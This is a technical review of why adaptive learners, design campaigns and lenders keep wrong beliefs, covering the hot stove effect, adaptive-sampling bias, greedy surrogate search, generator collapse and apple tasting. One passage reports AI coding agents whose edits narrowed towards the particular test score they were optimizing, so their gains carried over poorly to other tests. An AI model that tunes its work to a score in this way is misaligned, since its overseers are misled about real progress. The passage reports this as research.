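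Economists have found similar traps when the learner can choose from a continuous range. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, give the example of a firm that chooses a level x of advertising effort. Average sales are α + βx, the cost is x²/2, and the firm has to learn α and β. Suppose the true values are α = 1 and β = 2, so the best choice is x = 2, which earns an average profit of 3. If the firm believes that α = 2 and β = 1, it chooses x = 1 and expects average sales of 3. Sales at x = 1 do average 3, so the results don't contradict the firm's belief, although its average profit is only 2.5.

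Kaji and colleagues prove that a firm can stay near a wrong belief of this kind even if it values information and follows the best possible plan, as long as it values future profit less than present profit. If it starts out fairly sure of the belief, the probability that it stays near that belief can be as close to one as desired. The firm could learn more by trying other levels, but once its choices have settled, it gives up little profit in a small experiment and also learns little. The value of the information soon becomes too small to justify further experiments. Under their conditions, the firm knows that its plan will not reveal the true values and is right to follow it anyway. A campaign with a limited budget may be in a similar position, in which ruling out every decoy would use more of the budget than it is worth.

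### When changing circumstances expose the errors

Greedy selection can do much better when the circumstances change from round to round. In a contextual bandit problem, each round comes with a context, such as a new patient's medical history, and the best choice depends on it. A treatment that looks worse on average may still look better for some patients. A doctor choosing greedily then gives it to those patients and learns about it without deliberately experimenting.

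Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove this for two treatments whose effects are linear in the patient's characteristics. Their main condition, covariate diversity, requires patients to vary in every direction, even within the group for whom one treatment currently looks better. If X is the vector of a patient's characteristics, then for every vector u, the average of XXᵀ over all patients, with those for whom X·u < 0 counted as zero, must have a smallest eigenvalue of at least a fixed λ₀ > 0.

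However wrong the current estimates are, each treatment therefore has a probability of at least λ₀/x_max² of looking better for the next patient, where x_max is the greatest possible length of X. So the doctor keeps using both treatments, on patients who differ enough to reveal the effect of every characteristic. If close calls between the treatments are also not too common, a standard condition, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, the best rate any method can achieve. Without diversity, or with more than two treatments, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy selection succeeds with some probability.

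*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) shows that a little random variation in the options can be enough for greedy selection to succeed. In its model, an adversary chooses the features of every option in each round, and a small amount of random noise is then added to them. If one linear function determines the value of all the options, greedy selection needs no initial data. Its total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √(Td)/σ², where d is the number of features and σ is the size of the noise. If each option has its own function, greedy selection needs enough initial measurements of each. Without them, it has a constant probability of failing permanently on some problems. Under similar conditions, *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that greedy selection almost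 matches the best average regret any algorithm could achieve.

Decoys explain these results. Slivkins and colleagues prove that if the features of every option vary in all directions, independently of the other options, then any policy produces enough information to determine the whole linear function, which rules out every decoy. The same thing can happen in the manufacturing example. Suppose a fault prevents the team from using high temperature for one round. The decoy predicts 0 with both settings low and −0.4 with high pressure, so the team tests with both settings low. It measures −0.8 and learns the true function.

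Ruling out decoys seems to require both varied contexts and a model rigid enough to apply what it learns from one case to distant ones. A linear problem can still have a decoy if its contexts vary in only some directions. With Lipschitz models, almost every problem has a decoy even when there are contexts, because a measurement constrains predictions only for similar cases.

Greedy selection has some experimental support in contextual problems. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues in which it had lower regret than a wide range of other bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public data sets. But most design campaigns do not get this benefit, because they have the same objective and candidates in every round. A campaign that draws a fresh random pool of candidates each round, or designs for changing operating conditions, comes closer to getting it.

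### When the surrogate cannot represent the truth

All the guarantees so far assume the true model is on the learner's list. In practice, a surrogate for something as complicated as a molecule is at best an approximation. This does not always matter, since a team only needs to rank the best designs correctly.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give an example with two options whose true values are 20 and 3. The surrogate fixes the ratio of their values at 3, so it predicts 3θ and θ, with θ fitted to the data. Without noise, the fitted θ always lies between 3 and 6.7, for any mix of measurements. The predictions cannot both be right, but the surrogate always ranks the better option first, so greedy selection has no regret. The same is true if the options are worth 20 and 18, although the model's error is then much larger than the difference between the options.

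If the values were 18 and 20, however, θ would lie between 6 and 20, and the surrogate would always rank the worse option first, even if the team measured both options a thousand times. The team would have the data that contradict the surrogate, so the error is not in a blind spot. The team could avoid it by using measured values for tested designs, as in the previous section.

Banerjee and Gopalan generalise the favourable case to linear surrogates with d parameters. Such a surrogate can be fitted exactly to the true values of any d options that determine its parameters. If every such fit ranks the best option first, so does the fit to any mix of noiseless measurements. Under a slightly stronger version of this condition, they prove that two standard algorithms with some exploration have total regret that grows at most in proportion to √T, however large the surrogate's errors are. A team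 cannot check the condition during a campaign, because doing so would require the true values.

Outside these favourable cases, the guarantees are much weaker. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) reviews earlier results for linear surrogates that are wrong by at most ε for any option. The bounds on total regret include a term of about ε√d·T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. With 100 features, this term allows an average loss per round of about ten times the surrogate's largest error. Banerjee and Gopalan cite a proof that, in the worst case, every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T.

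When a surrogate cannot represent the truth, its best-fitting parameters depend on which designs the team measures. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study learners with such models, for example a monopolist who fits a straight line to a curved demand function. They prove that if behaviour settles down, the learner's choice is the best one according to the fitted model, and the model is the best available fit to the data that this choice produces. The learner's beliefs can then stay wrong even if it keeps experimenting. A decoy must give exactly the right value for its top design, but a surrogate that is too simple can get stuck even when that value is wrong, as long as no other parameters fit the team's data better.

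## Does the bias persist when measurements are noisy and poor-looking options are still tried?

The argument for asymmetric correction has so far relied mostly on exact measurements and on designs that the team never tests. In many campaigns, however, laboratory measurements of the same design vary, so one disappointing result may be bad luck. A team may also return to a design that disappointed it, though less often than to one that did well. Noise and retesting weaken the asymmetry but do not remove it.

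The hot stove effect has always concerned options with variable results, such as a good restaurant that happens to serve one bad meal. Denrell and March conclude that learning from experience is biased against risky and novel options. They find less bias in learners who adapt slowly or imprecisely, but such learners are also more likely to stay with options that really are poor.

### A two-period model

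Denrell extends the effect to learners who still sample a poor-looking option, but less often. For example, a firm might prefer graduates of university A but hire a few from university B when too few from A accept its offers.

In the model, a learner draws k payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If their average is above a cutoff c, the learner draws h more, and otherwise l more. The learner then averages all the draws. The expected value of this final average is

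−[σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] · e^(−c²k/2σ²).

This is negative when h is greater than l. It is positive when l is greater than h, so a team that repeated only its disappointing measurements would get averages that were too high.

In Denrell's example, the learner starts with two draws, then takes ten more if their average is positive and one more if it is negative. With σ = 1, the expected final average is −0.141, although the true mean is zero. In Denrell's simulation, 58.7% of final averages were negative, and the exact figure is 58.5%. The bias grows in proportion to σ, so it is −0.705 when σ is 5. If two designs are equally good, the one with more variable measurements will therefore tend to look worse.

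The formula also shows how much it helps to keep trying a poor-looking option. In every row below, the learner takes ten more draws after a positive start.

| Further draws after a negative start | Expected final average | Share of final averages below zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.235 | 68% |
| 1 | −0.141 | 59% |
| 2 | −0.094 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.034 | 52% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |

A single further draw removes 40% of the bias that complete avoidance would cause.

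### Why an average of unbiased draws is biased

Good luck in the early draws is diluted much more than bad luck, because the learner takes more draws after a good start. Suppose later draws average zero in expectation. If the first two draws average +1, the learner takes ten more, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the learner takes only one more, and the expected final average is −2/3.

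With σ = 1, the first average has a mean of +0.56 after a positive start and −0.56 after a negative one. By the end, these means have shrunk to +0.09 and −0.38, and their midpoint is −0.14.

Denrell proves that the bias is negative for any payoff distribution with a finite mean if a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample. The first k draws have weight w = k/(k + n) in the final average, where n is the number of later draws. The bias equals the covariance between w and the first average, which is negative because w falls as the first average rises. Denrell proves a similar result for learners who give recent payoffs more weight.

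For a simple average, the bias disappears as draws accumulate. It can persist longer in learners that keep discounting old results. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* describes a standard model in which the learner moves its estimate of an option part of the way towards each new payoff and chooses options with higher estimates more often. Although every option keeps some chance of being chosen, these learners tend to prefer a safe option to a better risky one.

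### Learners who allow for small samples

The learner in this model trusts an average of three draws as much as an average of twelve. A Bayesian learner would trust the smaller sample less, and would start from a prior, a distribution of how good such options usually are. Denrell proves that this removes the bias in one sense, because the learner's final estimates, averaged over all options drawn from the prior, equal the prior mean. A Bayesian learner's current estimate is already its best forecast of its later estimate, so deciding how many more draws to take cannot shift the estimate on average.

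Even so, most Bayesian learners end up below the prior mean. Suppose the true means follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise also has variance 1, and the sampling rule is the same as before. Then 53.4% of final beliefs are negative, although only half of the true means are. The beliefs still average zero because the positive ones, which rest on larger samples, are about 15% further from zero. With a noise standard deviation of 5, the share of negative beliefs is 57.7%. (Denrell gives this figure for a variance of 5, but the share for that variance is 55.9%.)

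Knowing that estimates are unbiased on average across all designs does little to help a team find the best one. Bayesian learners pull their estimates towards the prior mean, so they tend to underestimate exceptionally good options until they have measured them many times. In another of Denrell's examples, with the same prior and a noise variance of 1, an option with a true value of 5 has an expected estimate of only 2.5 after one draw. Learners overestimate exceptionally bad options for the same reason, but this does a team little harm.

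### An experiment on people

In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) tested whether people form lasting false beliefs when they see only the results of what they choose. The 101 online participants played beekeepers. The 16 varieties of bee differed in four features, such as the number of legs, and the four varieties with a particular combination of two features were dangerous. In each of 64 trials, participants saw a bee and chose whether to harvest its hive. Harvesting earned them 2 cents if the bee was friendly and lost them 10 cents if it was dangerous.

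One group learned what a bee was like only if they harvested, while the other group learned either way. Both then took a surprise test with no feedback.

| | Feedback only after harvesting | Feedback every time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the test | 71.5% | 81.5% |
| Believed share of dangerous hives (true share 25%) | 35.8% | 28.2% |

The difference in test accuracy was statistically significant, but the difference in beliefs narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Participants with limited feedback more often followed a rule based on a single feature, which led them to avoid some friendly bees along with the dangerous ones. In a simulation of a similar task, a learning model developed the same lasting bias when it received feedback only on what it chose, but not when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen trials.

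This supports the general idea but doesn't test Denrell's model, because each variety of bee always gave the same result. The false beliefs came from poor generalisation, as with a decoy, rather than from noise. Rich and Gureckis note that the original effect, with a single variable option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. *The road not taken* (2026) reports a closer test, in which participants chose between two identical options after misleading early evidence that one was better. The false impression lasted when a good outcome meant escaping something unpleasant, but not when it meant winning money.

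People may also be slow to notice improvement for reasons other than missing feedback. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants adapted less well to an option that was getting better than to one that was getting worse, even when they saw the results of both options. In the second part of the task, they made the better choice 52% of the time when the option was improving and 64% when it was getting worse. When they saw only the results of the option they chose, the figures were 44% and 67%. That gap is about twice as large, so missing feedback seems to explain only part of it.

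### Which averages are too low, and which are too high

Statisticians have studied the same bias as a problem in data analysis. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that when a procedure chooses what to sample from earlier results, the average for each option is too low in expectation under two conditions:

- **Exploit:** if the procedure would choose an option, it would also choose it if that option's average were higher and everything else were the same.
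- **Independence of irrelevant options:** if the procedure does not choose an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it chooses.

Greedy selection meets both conditions, and so do several rules that explore. The bias is zero only if an option's results have no effect on how often the procedure samples it.

A small case shows how this works. Two options each succeed half the time. A team tries both once, then tries the more successful one again, choosing the first option if they tie. For the first option there are three possibilities:

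- It succeeds (probability 1/2). The team tries it again, and its average is 0.75 in expectation.
- Both options fail (probability 1/4). The team tries it again, and its average is 0.25 in expectation.
- It fails and the other option succeeds (probability 1/4). The team leaves it with an average of 0.

Its overall expected average is 0.4375, not 0.5.

Nie and colleagues' result is compatible with the optimizer's curse, by which the apparent winner is usually overestimated. Their result applies to an option and a number of rounds that the analyst fixed in advance, whereas the winner can be a different option in each run. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate three sources of bias. Sampling an option more when it does well lowers its expected sample average. Stopping sooner when it does well raises that average,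 and so does reporting an option because it did well.

For an option that the analyst picks in advance, they prove that

bias = −Cov(average, number of draws) / E[number of draws].

Each draw has expected value μ whenever it happens, so the expected sum of the draws is μ times the expected number of draws. The sum is also the average times the number of draws. By the definition of covariance, the bias of the average is therefore minus its covariance with the number of draws, divided by the expected number of draws. An option that gets more draws when its average is high has a negative bias. Flipping a fair coin until the first head gives a positive bias, with an expected share of heads of 69% instead of 50%, because the share is higher when there are fewer flips.

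When all three sources are present, the total bias can go either way. For lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best option, Shin and colleagues prove that the average measured value of the option it reports is always too high in expectation. They warn that Nie and colleagues' title could mislead practitioners into thinking the measured values of their best options are conservative.

### Correcting the averages

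Nie and colleagues consider two main corrections. The simpler one is to take two measurements every time, using one to decide what to measure next and the other only to estimate the option's value. The resulting estimates are unbiased, but half the measurements can't be used to decide what to measure next.

The alternative, conditional maximum likelihood, estimates the true means as the values that make the results most likely, given the sequence of choices the procedure made. If the procedure dropped an option after a low result, that result was more likely than usual to be below the option's true mean, so the method raises the estimate. To use this method, the team has to know the exact selection rule and add random noise to it while collecting the data.

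In simulations with five options and 40 rounds of greedy selection, the original bias was −0.37. Conditional maximum likelihood reduced the bias to 16% of its original size and roughly halved the mean squared error, while splitting the measurements increased the error by 7%. With two options and 1,000 rounds, conditional maximum likelihood cut the error to 0.4% of its original size.

Much of that improvement probably comes from the added noise. The two options had true means of 1 and 0.75, and with that much noise, the procedure would choose the worse one about 44% of the time even if it used the exact means. That is close to equal sampling, which would remove most of the bias without any special estimator. Neither correction can repair a data set that a team has already collected in the ordinary way.

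### When a campaign repeats only its apparent winners

A biased average is a different problem from a wrong belief about an untested design, which has no measurements and so no average to correct. The error in that belief comes from how the surrogate generalises. Neither problem necessarily leads to a wrong final choice, and a wrong choice is possible without bias. Suppose two designs have true values of 7 and 6, and a team measures each once with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Both measurements are unbiased, but the worse design gets the higher measurement 24% of the time.

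Many teams would now repeat the measurement of whichever design looks better. Suppose this team repeats it until it knows the value almost exactly, and does the same for the other design if that one then takes the lead. The better design loses only if its single measurement was below 6 and below its rival's first measurement, which happens 11% of the time. Repeating only the leader's measurement therefore prevents more than half of the wrong choices, but further repeats of the winner cannot prevent the rest. Measuring both designs twice before choosing which to repeat would reduce wrong choices to about 5%.

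The remaining errors are lopsided. The team either knows the better design's value or estimates it at less than 6, so it never overestimates that design. It may still overestimate the worse design, but by less than 1, too little to change the choice.

Repeated measurements can also give an unbiased estimate of the winning design's performance if the team chooses the design first, then takes a fixed number of new measurements and averages only those. Including the measurements used to choose it would usually make the estimate too high.

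Selective repetition affects the surrogate too, especially if the team trains it on one average per design and weights the averages equally. Suppose a campaign used Denrell's sampling rule on many designs that were all truly worth 0. The mean of the designs' averages would be close to −0.141, but the mean of all the individual measurements would be close to 0, because designs with lucky starts would contribute more measurements. Weighting each measurement equally therefore helps the surrogate estimate the value of a group of similar designs. It helps much less with a single excellent design that has one unlucky measurement and no similar designs in the data.

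## How do blind spots grow from round to round?

An early error lasts when later rounds collect no evidence about the designs it concerns. The campaign does not measure the region around those designs because the surrogate rates it low, so the region becomes a blind spot.

### A misleading start

*A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces* (Jones, 2001) uses simple one-variable curves to show how a search can go wrong from its first few measurements. Lower values are better in these examples, so the harmful error is a prediction that is too high.

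Method 1 fits a quadratic to the measurements, measures the true curve where the quadratic is lowest, then refits and repeats. In Jones's example, the true curve has two valleys and the search starts with eight measurements. The quadratic's lowest point is not close to the bottom of either valley. Measuring there hardly changes the fit, so the next round proposes almost the same point, and the search stalls without reaching even a local minimum. More data may not help, because a quadratic has only one valley and cannot fit a curve with two.

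Method 2 uses a surface that passes exactly through every measurement, so it can match the shape of the true curve wherever there are enough data. On the same curve, the surface is lowest near the right-hand valley. By the third round the search has found the bottom of that valley very accurately, but it never goes to the left-hand valley, which is deeper.

Method 2 can also stop at a point that isn't even a local optimum. In another of Jones's examples, the surface is lowest at a point the search has already measured. Measuring it again adds no information, although the true curve slopes there and lower values lie close by. Jones suggests measuring slightly to either side, which forces the surface's slope to match the curve's. This fixes that example but not the next one, where the true curve is flat at the chosen point but not at a minimum.

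In *Model-Assisted Pattern Search Methods for Optimizing Expensive Computer Simulations*, Siefert, Torczon and Trosset counted how often a search similar to Method 2 found the best valley. They allowed 50 measurements per run and made 1,000 runs on each of five standard test functions. The search succeeded in 897 runs on one function and 566 on another, but in only 181 to 261 on the other three. On those three functions, every run still beat at least three-quarters of the runs in which a team made 49 measurements at once and used the last to test the design the surrogate predicted would be best. A team could therefore be pleased with its result and still have missed the best design. Some of the unsuccessful runs may have run out of measurements. A version that also favoured uncertain points succeeded more often on four of the five functions.

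### Data pile up around the incumbent

Greedy selection adds measurements where the surrogate's predictions are high. The surrogate becomes more accurate there, but its predictions elsewhere still depend on the starting data and can get worse.

Suppose a process has one setting, from 0 to 10, and the team again wants the highest value it can get. The true value is 9 at setting 0, falls to 3 at setting 4 and rises to 8 at setting 10. The team starts with measurements of 5, 3.5 and 6.5 at settings 2, 5 and 8, and fits a straight line to them as its surrogate. In each round, it tests the untested setting with the highest predicted value, until its budget runs out.

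| Settings measured | Prediction for setting 0 (true value 9) | Average error for settings 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 3.75 | 1.00 |
| 2, 5, 8, 10 | 3.07 | 0.45 |
| 2, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 2.99 | 0.42 |
| 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2.89 | 0.42 |

(The true values at settings 7, 8, 9 and 10 are 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.)

The new measurements are all correct and make the surrogate more accurate at the high settings. But they also tilt the line further, which lowers its prediction for the best setting. After three rounds, the team has twice as much data, and the surrogate underestimates the best setting by more than it did at the start.

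A more flexible surrogate could gain accuracy at one end without losing it at the other. However, many flexible surrogates predict roughly the average of the data at points far from any measurement. Kriging, a common method that also estimates its own uncertainty, usually does this. The average of the measurements cannot be higher than the best of them, so greedy selection does not favor a remote region over the incumbent.

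### Measurements that cannot refute the leading hypothesis

Extra data can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same results. A decoy is the extreme case, because it exactly predicts the value of the design it ranks highest. *Accelerating Quantum Materials Characterization* (Ratcliff, 2026) describes a related problem in simulated neutron experiments, where a program has to identify the correct model of a material's magnetism rather than the best design. The program works in a similar loop. It fits several models to the data, weights them by how well they fit, and uses the weights to choose the next measurement.

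Ratcliff calls the problem "silent-data posterior lock-in". Silent data are readings close to zero that several models predict equally well, so they do little to show which model is right. If a wrong model looks most probable early on, the program favours measurements that pin down that model's parameters, usually where the signal is strong. It puts off measuring the weak signals that could show the model to be wrong.

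The mathematics explains why. Suppose model A has one bright peak, while the correct model, B, has the same peak and a faint second one. The value of a measurement at energy E for telling them apart is

[I_B(E) − I_A(E)]² / (2σ²(E)),

where I is the intensity each model predicts and σ is the measurement uncertainty. This is greatest at the faint peak. The value of a measurement for refining model A depends instead on how much A's prediction changes when its parameters change. That is greatest on the steep sides of the bright peak and very small at the faint one, because A has no peak there. The more weight A has, the more the second quantity dominates the choice.

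Ratcliff tested this with a faint peak 5% as high as the bright one and four starting measurements, all on the bright peak. Each selection rule had five runs:

| How the program chose measurements | Runs that clearly identified the correct model | Median measurements needed in those runs | Median measurements with the wrong model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine the leading model | 2 of 5 | 30 | 25 |
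| Explore where uncertainty is high | 5 of 5 | 29 | 15 |
| Add checks where the top two models disagree most | 5 of 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Add checks chosen by a group of language models | 5 of 5 | 9 | 0 |

In a second, more realistic test, refinement alone succeeded in all five runs but needed a median of 23 measurements, compared with 8 for either kind of check. The language models did no better than the simple disagreement rule in either test, so the benefit came from trying to refute the leading candidate.

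Comparing only the top two models can still miss the decisive measurement. Ratcliff built a case with three models in which the top two included a faint feature and the third did not. With the top-two comparison, that feature was never measured, and the correct model ended with a weight of 67%, about the same as with no checks. Comparing the top model with every other model led to a measurement of the feature and raised the weight to 84%. This was a single run on a problem designed to make the top-two comparison fail.

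A program's starting weights can also persist. In another simulation, Ratcliff compared the model weights after 40, 60 and 90 measurements. With the usual starting weights, which favoured the correct model over a simpler rival by seven to one, the correct model led by about 2.58 to one at all three points. With equal starting weights, the rival led by about 2.72 to one. The starting weights and the standard penalty for the correct model's extra parameter are enough to produce these ratios, so the measurements seem to have had no effect on this comparison. But Ratcliff's main fits decisively favoured the correct model, which suggests that the result depends on how the program does the fitting.

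All of these experiments are simulations, and the correct model was always among the candidates.

### A generator that stops proposing some designs

In the examples so far, the neglected design was always available to test. Some campaigns have no fixed list of candidates and instead use a generator, a model that proposes new designs such as protein sequences. They retrain the generator on the designs that scored well, so it then proposes more designs like those and fewer of all other kinds.

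Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, analyse a simple version of this loop. The generator is a normal distribution. In each round it produces samples, a selection rule keeps the fraction closest to some target, and the kept samples join all the earlier data. The next generator is a normal distribution fitted to the whole pool. They prove that, if the process starts close enough to the target, the generator's average moves to the target and its variance shrinks to zero, even though the old data is kept. In the same model without selection, keeping the old data prevents this collapse, and with 200 samples per round the expected variance never falls below about 99% of its starting value.

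The variance shrinks at least as fast as t^(−ψ), where t is the number of rounds and ψ depends on how strict the selection is. A one-dimensional case shows where this comes from. Suppose the generator is already centred on the target and the rule keeps the closest quarter of its samples. Those samples have only about 3% of the generator's variance. In round t they make up a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the pool, so the pool's variance falls by a factor of

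1 − 0.97/(t + 1).

Multiplying these factors gives a variance of about 10% of the original after ten rounds and about 1% after 100. The share of unusual designs falls much more sharply. Designs at least two of the original standard deviations from the target make up about 5% of proposals in the first round, but fewer than one in a billion after ten rounds.

This is what the team wants if the target really is the best design, but it does harm when selection favours the wrong region. Qiao and colleagues illustrate the harm with an image generator, keeping the generated images most similar to a reference set of only aeroplanes. The nine other classes quickly lost their share of the training data.

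In further tests, the reference sets contained uneven mixtures of classes. On two of three image collections, two of the three standard selection methods led to worse images after ten rounds than random selection did. On the third collection, which consisted of faces, all three methods beat random selection. Qiao and colleagues think this is because even a biased set of faces shows what faces in general look like. Combining information from several reference sets beat random selection on all three collections.

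The problem affects more than one type of generator. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a similar loss of rare cases in image and language models that train repeatedly on their own output. *ProteinZero* (2025), which trains a protein generator on the scores of its own designs, warns that such training can narrow the output even when many solutions would work. It adds a term rewarding variety to the training objective. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting scoring rules, so that no single preference determines which outputs are kept.

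If a surrogate scores a good design too low, a better surrogate would move it up the list, but even a perfect surrogate can't recover a design that a narrowed generator no longer proposes. The team could check every prediction and find no errors, because the missing design isn't among those scored. To recover it, the team would have to change how it produces candidates, for example by bringing back an earlier generator or adding designs from another source.

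Proposals can narrow even when nobody retrains the generator. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, studied AI agents that edit the code used to train or prompt another model. After each edit, the system runs the new code and keeps the edit if a test score improves. The agent's parameters stay fixed, but it works from the current code and a summary of earlier attempts. Over 500 rounds, the number of different kinds of edit fell by 50–70% on four tasks. The wording of the edits remained as varied as before, so a team that tracked only how different the code changes looked would have missed the narrowing.

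Making the agent's output more random had little effect, but favouring rare kinds of edit and rejecting near-duplicates reduced the fall in variety between rounds 60 and 300 from 68% to 28%. This did not raise scores on the test the system was optimizing, so there is no sign by that measure that the narrowing had hidden better edits. But the share of the improvement that carried over to tests not used in the search rose from 41% to 67%. The narrower search had found edits that particularly suited the test being optimized.

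### Why stopping rules cannot tell success from failure

Premature convergence means settling on a design or region while a clearly better one remains untested. During a campaign it looks much like success, because in both cases the best design so far stops improving, new proposals resemble old ones, and the surrogate predicts little further gain.

Common stopping rules are based on these signs. *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) lists several, including a best value that has not improved for a set number of rounds and a predicted gain below some threshold. Its own rule stops the search when the next proposed point is very close to one already measured. That is reasonable when measurements are exact, since repeating one would add no information. But the rule would also stop the search in Jones's example where the surface is lowest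 at a measured point that is not a minimum.

A lack of recent improvement can mislead in two ways. A search that has exhausted one region stops improving even if there is a better region elsewhere. There may also be a bad round while the search is still making progress. In another of Jones's examples, the search overshoots a valley and its next measurement is no better than the last, although further rounds would clearly reach the bottom.

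Rules based on predicted gain often use expected improvement, the average amount by which a design would beat the incumbent if the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty were right. A design that fails to beat the incumbent counts as zero. For a prediction μ with standard deviation s and an incumbent worth v, it equals

s[uΦ(u) + φ(u)], with u = (μ − v)/s,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution.

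In the earlier six-design campaign, the team stopped with an incumbent worth 7 and two untested designs, D and E, with predicted values of 4 and 5. If the surrogate gives each prediction a standard deviation of 1, the expected improvement is about 0.0004 for D and 0.008 for E, so a team with a threshold of 0.01 would stop. D is actually worth 9, so testing it would have improved the result by 2. If D had been worth 4, as predicted, stopping would have been correct, but the team would have had the same data and expected improvements, so no rule that uses only those data and predictions can distinguish the two cases.

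*Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves that expected improvement shrinks to zero as the incumbent approaches the best design, provided the surrogate becomes accurate and certain. A successful search therefore triggers the stopping rule eventually, but a bad surrogate can trigger it too. In Jones's most extreme example, the true curve is a sine wave and every starting measurement happens to fall on a crest. Because the measurements are all equal, kriging predicts a flat curve with no uncertainty. Expected improvement is then zero everywhere, and since Jones is minimising, the search would stop after measuring only the worst points on the curve.

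Many teams stop when they have used up a fixed budget. Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, object that this gives no indication of how close the result is to the best possible, and that some alternatives certify only that a design is good compared with its neighbours. Their rule calculates an upper limit on regret and stops when that limit falls below ε. The regret is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The team chooses both ε and δ.

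This guarantee applies to a search that gives uncertain designs extra credit, not to greedy selection. It also assumes that the true function is drawn at random from the surrogate's starting distribution, so the surrogate's assumptions about how smooth and variable the function is must be right. A misleading starting sample can lead a team to choose the wrong assumptions, as in the sine wave example.

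Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Jones cites a theorem by Törn and Žilinskas that a search is guaranteed to find the best point of every continuous function only if its measurements eventually come arbitrarily close to every point. Otherwise the function could have a narrow dip in a gap that the search never enters. No campaign can measure everywhere, but Jones concludes that a search needs some feature that makes it return to neglected regions from time to time, which Methods 1 and 2 lack.

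## What happens when only accepted or flagged cases are ever labelled?

A bank finds out whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it approves the loan. Researchers call this one-sided feedback. It occurs wherever an organisation uses a model to accept or reject cases one at a time and sees the outcomes only of those it accepts.

In these decisions, unlike in a design campaign, the model has to place each case above or below a cutoff instead of finding the best one. A rejected applicant also may not come back, so the bank may only be able to correct its predictions for similar applicants in future. The asymmetry is otherwise the same, because a bad loan adds a default to the data while a wrongful refusal adds nothing. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) call a model that gets stuck making such refusals "self-fulfilling" in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*.

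### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) gave the problem its standard form. A learner sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out which of the discarded apples were good.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) uses two simple cases to show how lopsided learning becomes when the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Suppose there are many varieties, and the apples of each variety are either all good or all bad. If exactly one variety is bad, the learner can taste everything until it meets a bad apple, and it makes at most one mistake. If exactly one variety is good, the number of mistakes must grow roughly as √T, where T is the number of apples. A learner told the truth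 about every apple would make at most one mistake in either case.

Suppose 10,000 apples arrive, 100 from each of 100 varieties, and only one variety is good. Tasting one apple of every variety results in 99 mistakes. Ignoring a variety avoids one mistake if it is bad, but causes 100 if it is the good one.

Helmbold and colleagues' general solution is to take a method designed for full feedback and make it taste, at random, some of the apples it would discard. Suppose the original method makes at most M₊ false acceptances and M₋ false rejections. As Raman and colleagues report, the modified method then makes on average at most

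M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

mistakes. The second term comes from a trade-off. If the learner tastes each would-be discard with probability p, it wastes at most pT tastings on rotten apples. Each false rejection recurs about 1/p times before a tasting exposes it, which adds up to M₋/p mistakes. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest when p = √(M₋/T). With 10,000 apples and M₋ = 1, the learner should taste 1% of its discards and can expect up to 200 mistakes from this term. A false acceptance costs only one mistake however large T is, because the learner discovers it at once.

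The learner can do without random choices. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives a method that tracks every hypothesis the data have not yet ruled out and counts how many of the discarded apples each one predicted were good. A hypothesis gains weight as its count rises, and the learner tastes an apple when the hypotheses that predict it is good have enough combined weight. When one hypothesis is exactly right, the method makes at most about √(log T) times as many mistakes as a randomised one. When even the best hypothesis makes k mistakes, the gap is larger. On problems that are hard but learnable, mistakes then grow roughly as √(kT), compared with k + √T for a randomised method. For T = 10,000 and k = 100, that is about 1,000 against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

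### How a group can be shut out for good

Many lenders would simply fit a model to the loans they had made and approve every applicant whose predicted value was above a cutoff. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that this greedy rule can keep losing money at a constant rate.

In their model, each applicant has a vector of features x. The applicant's value to the lender is μ(x·β) plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, where μ is a known increasing function and the lender has to learn β. A tenth of applicants form a group with the same vector, v. Everyone else's vector is at right angles to v, so the lender can learn about the group only from its own members.

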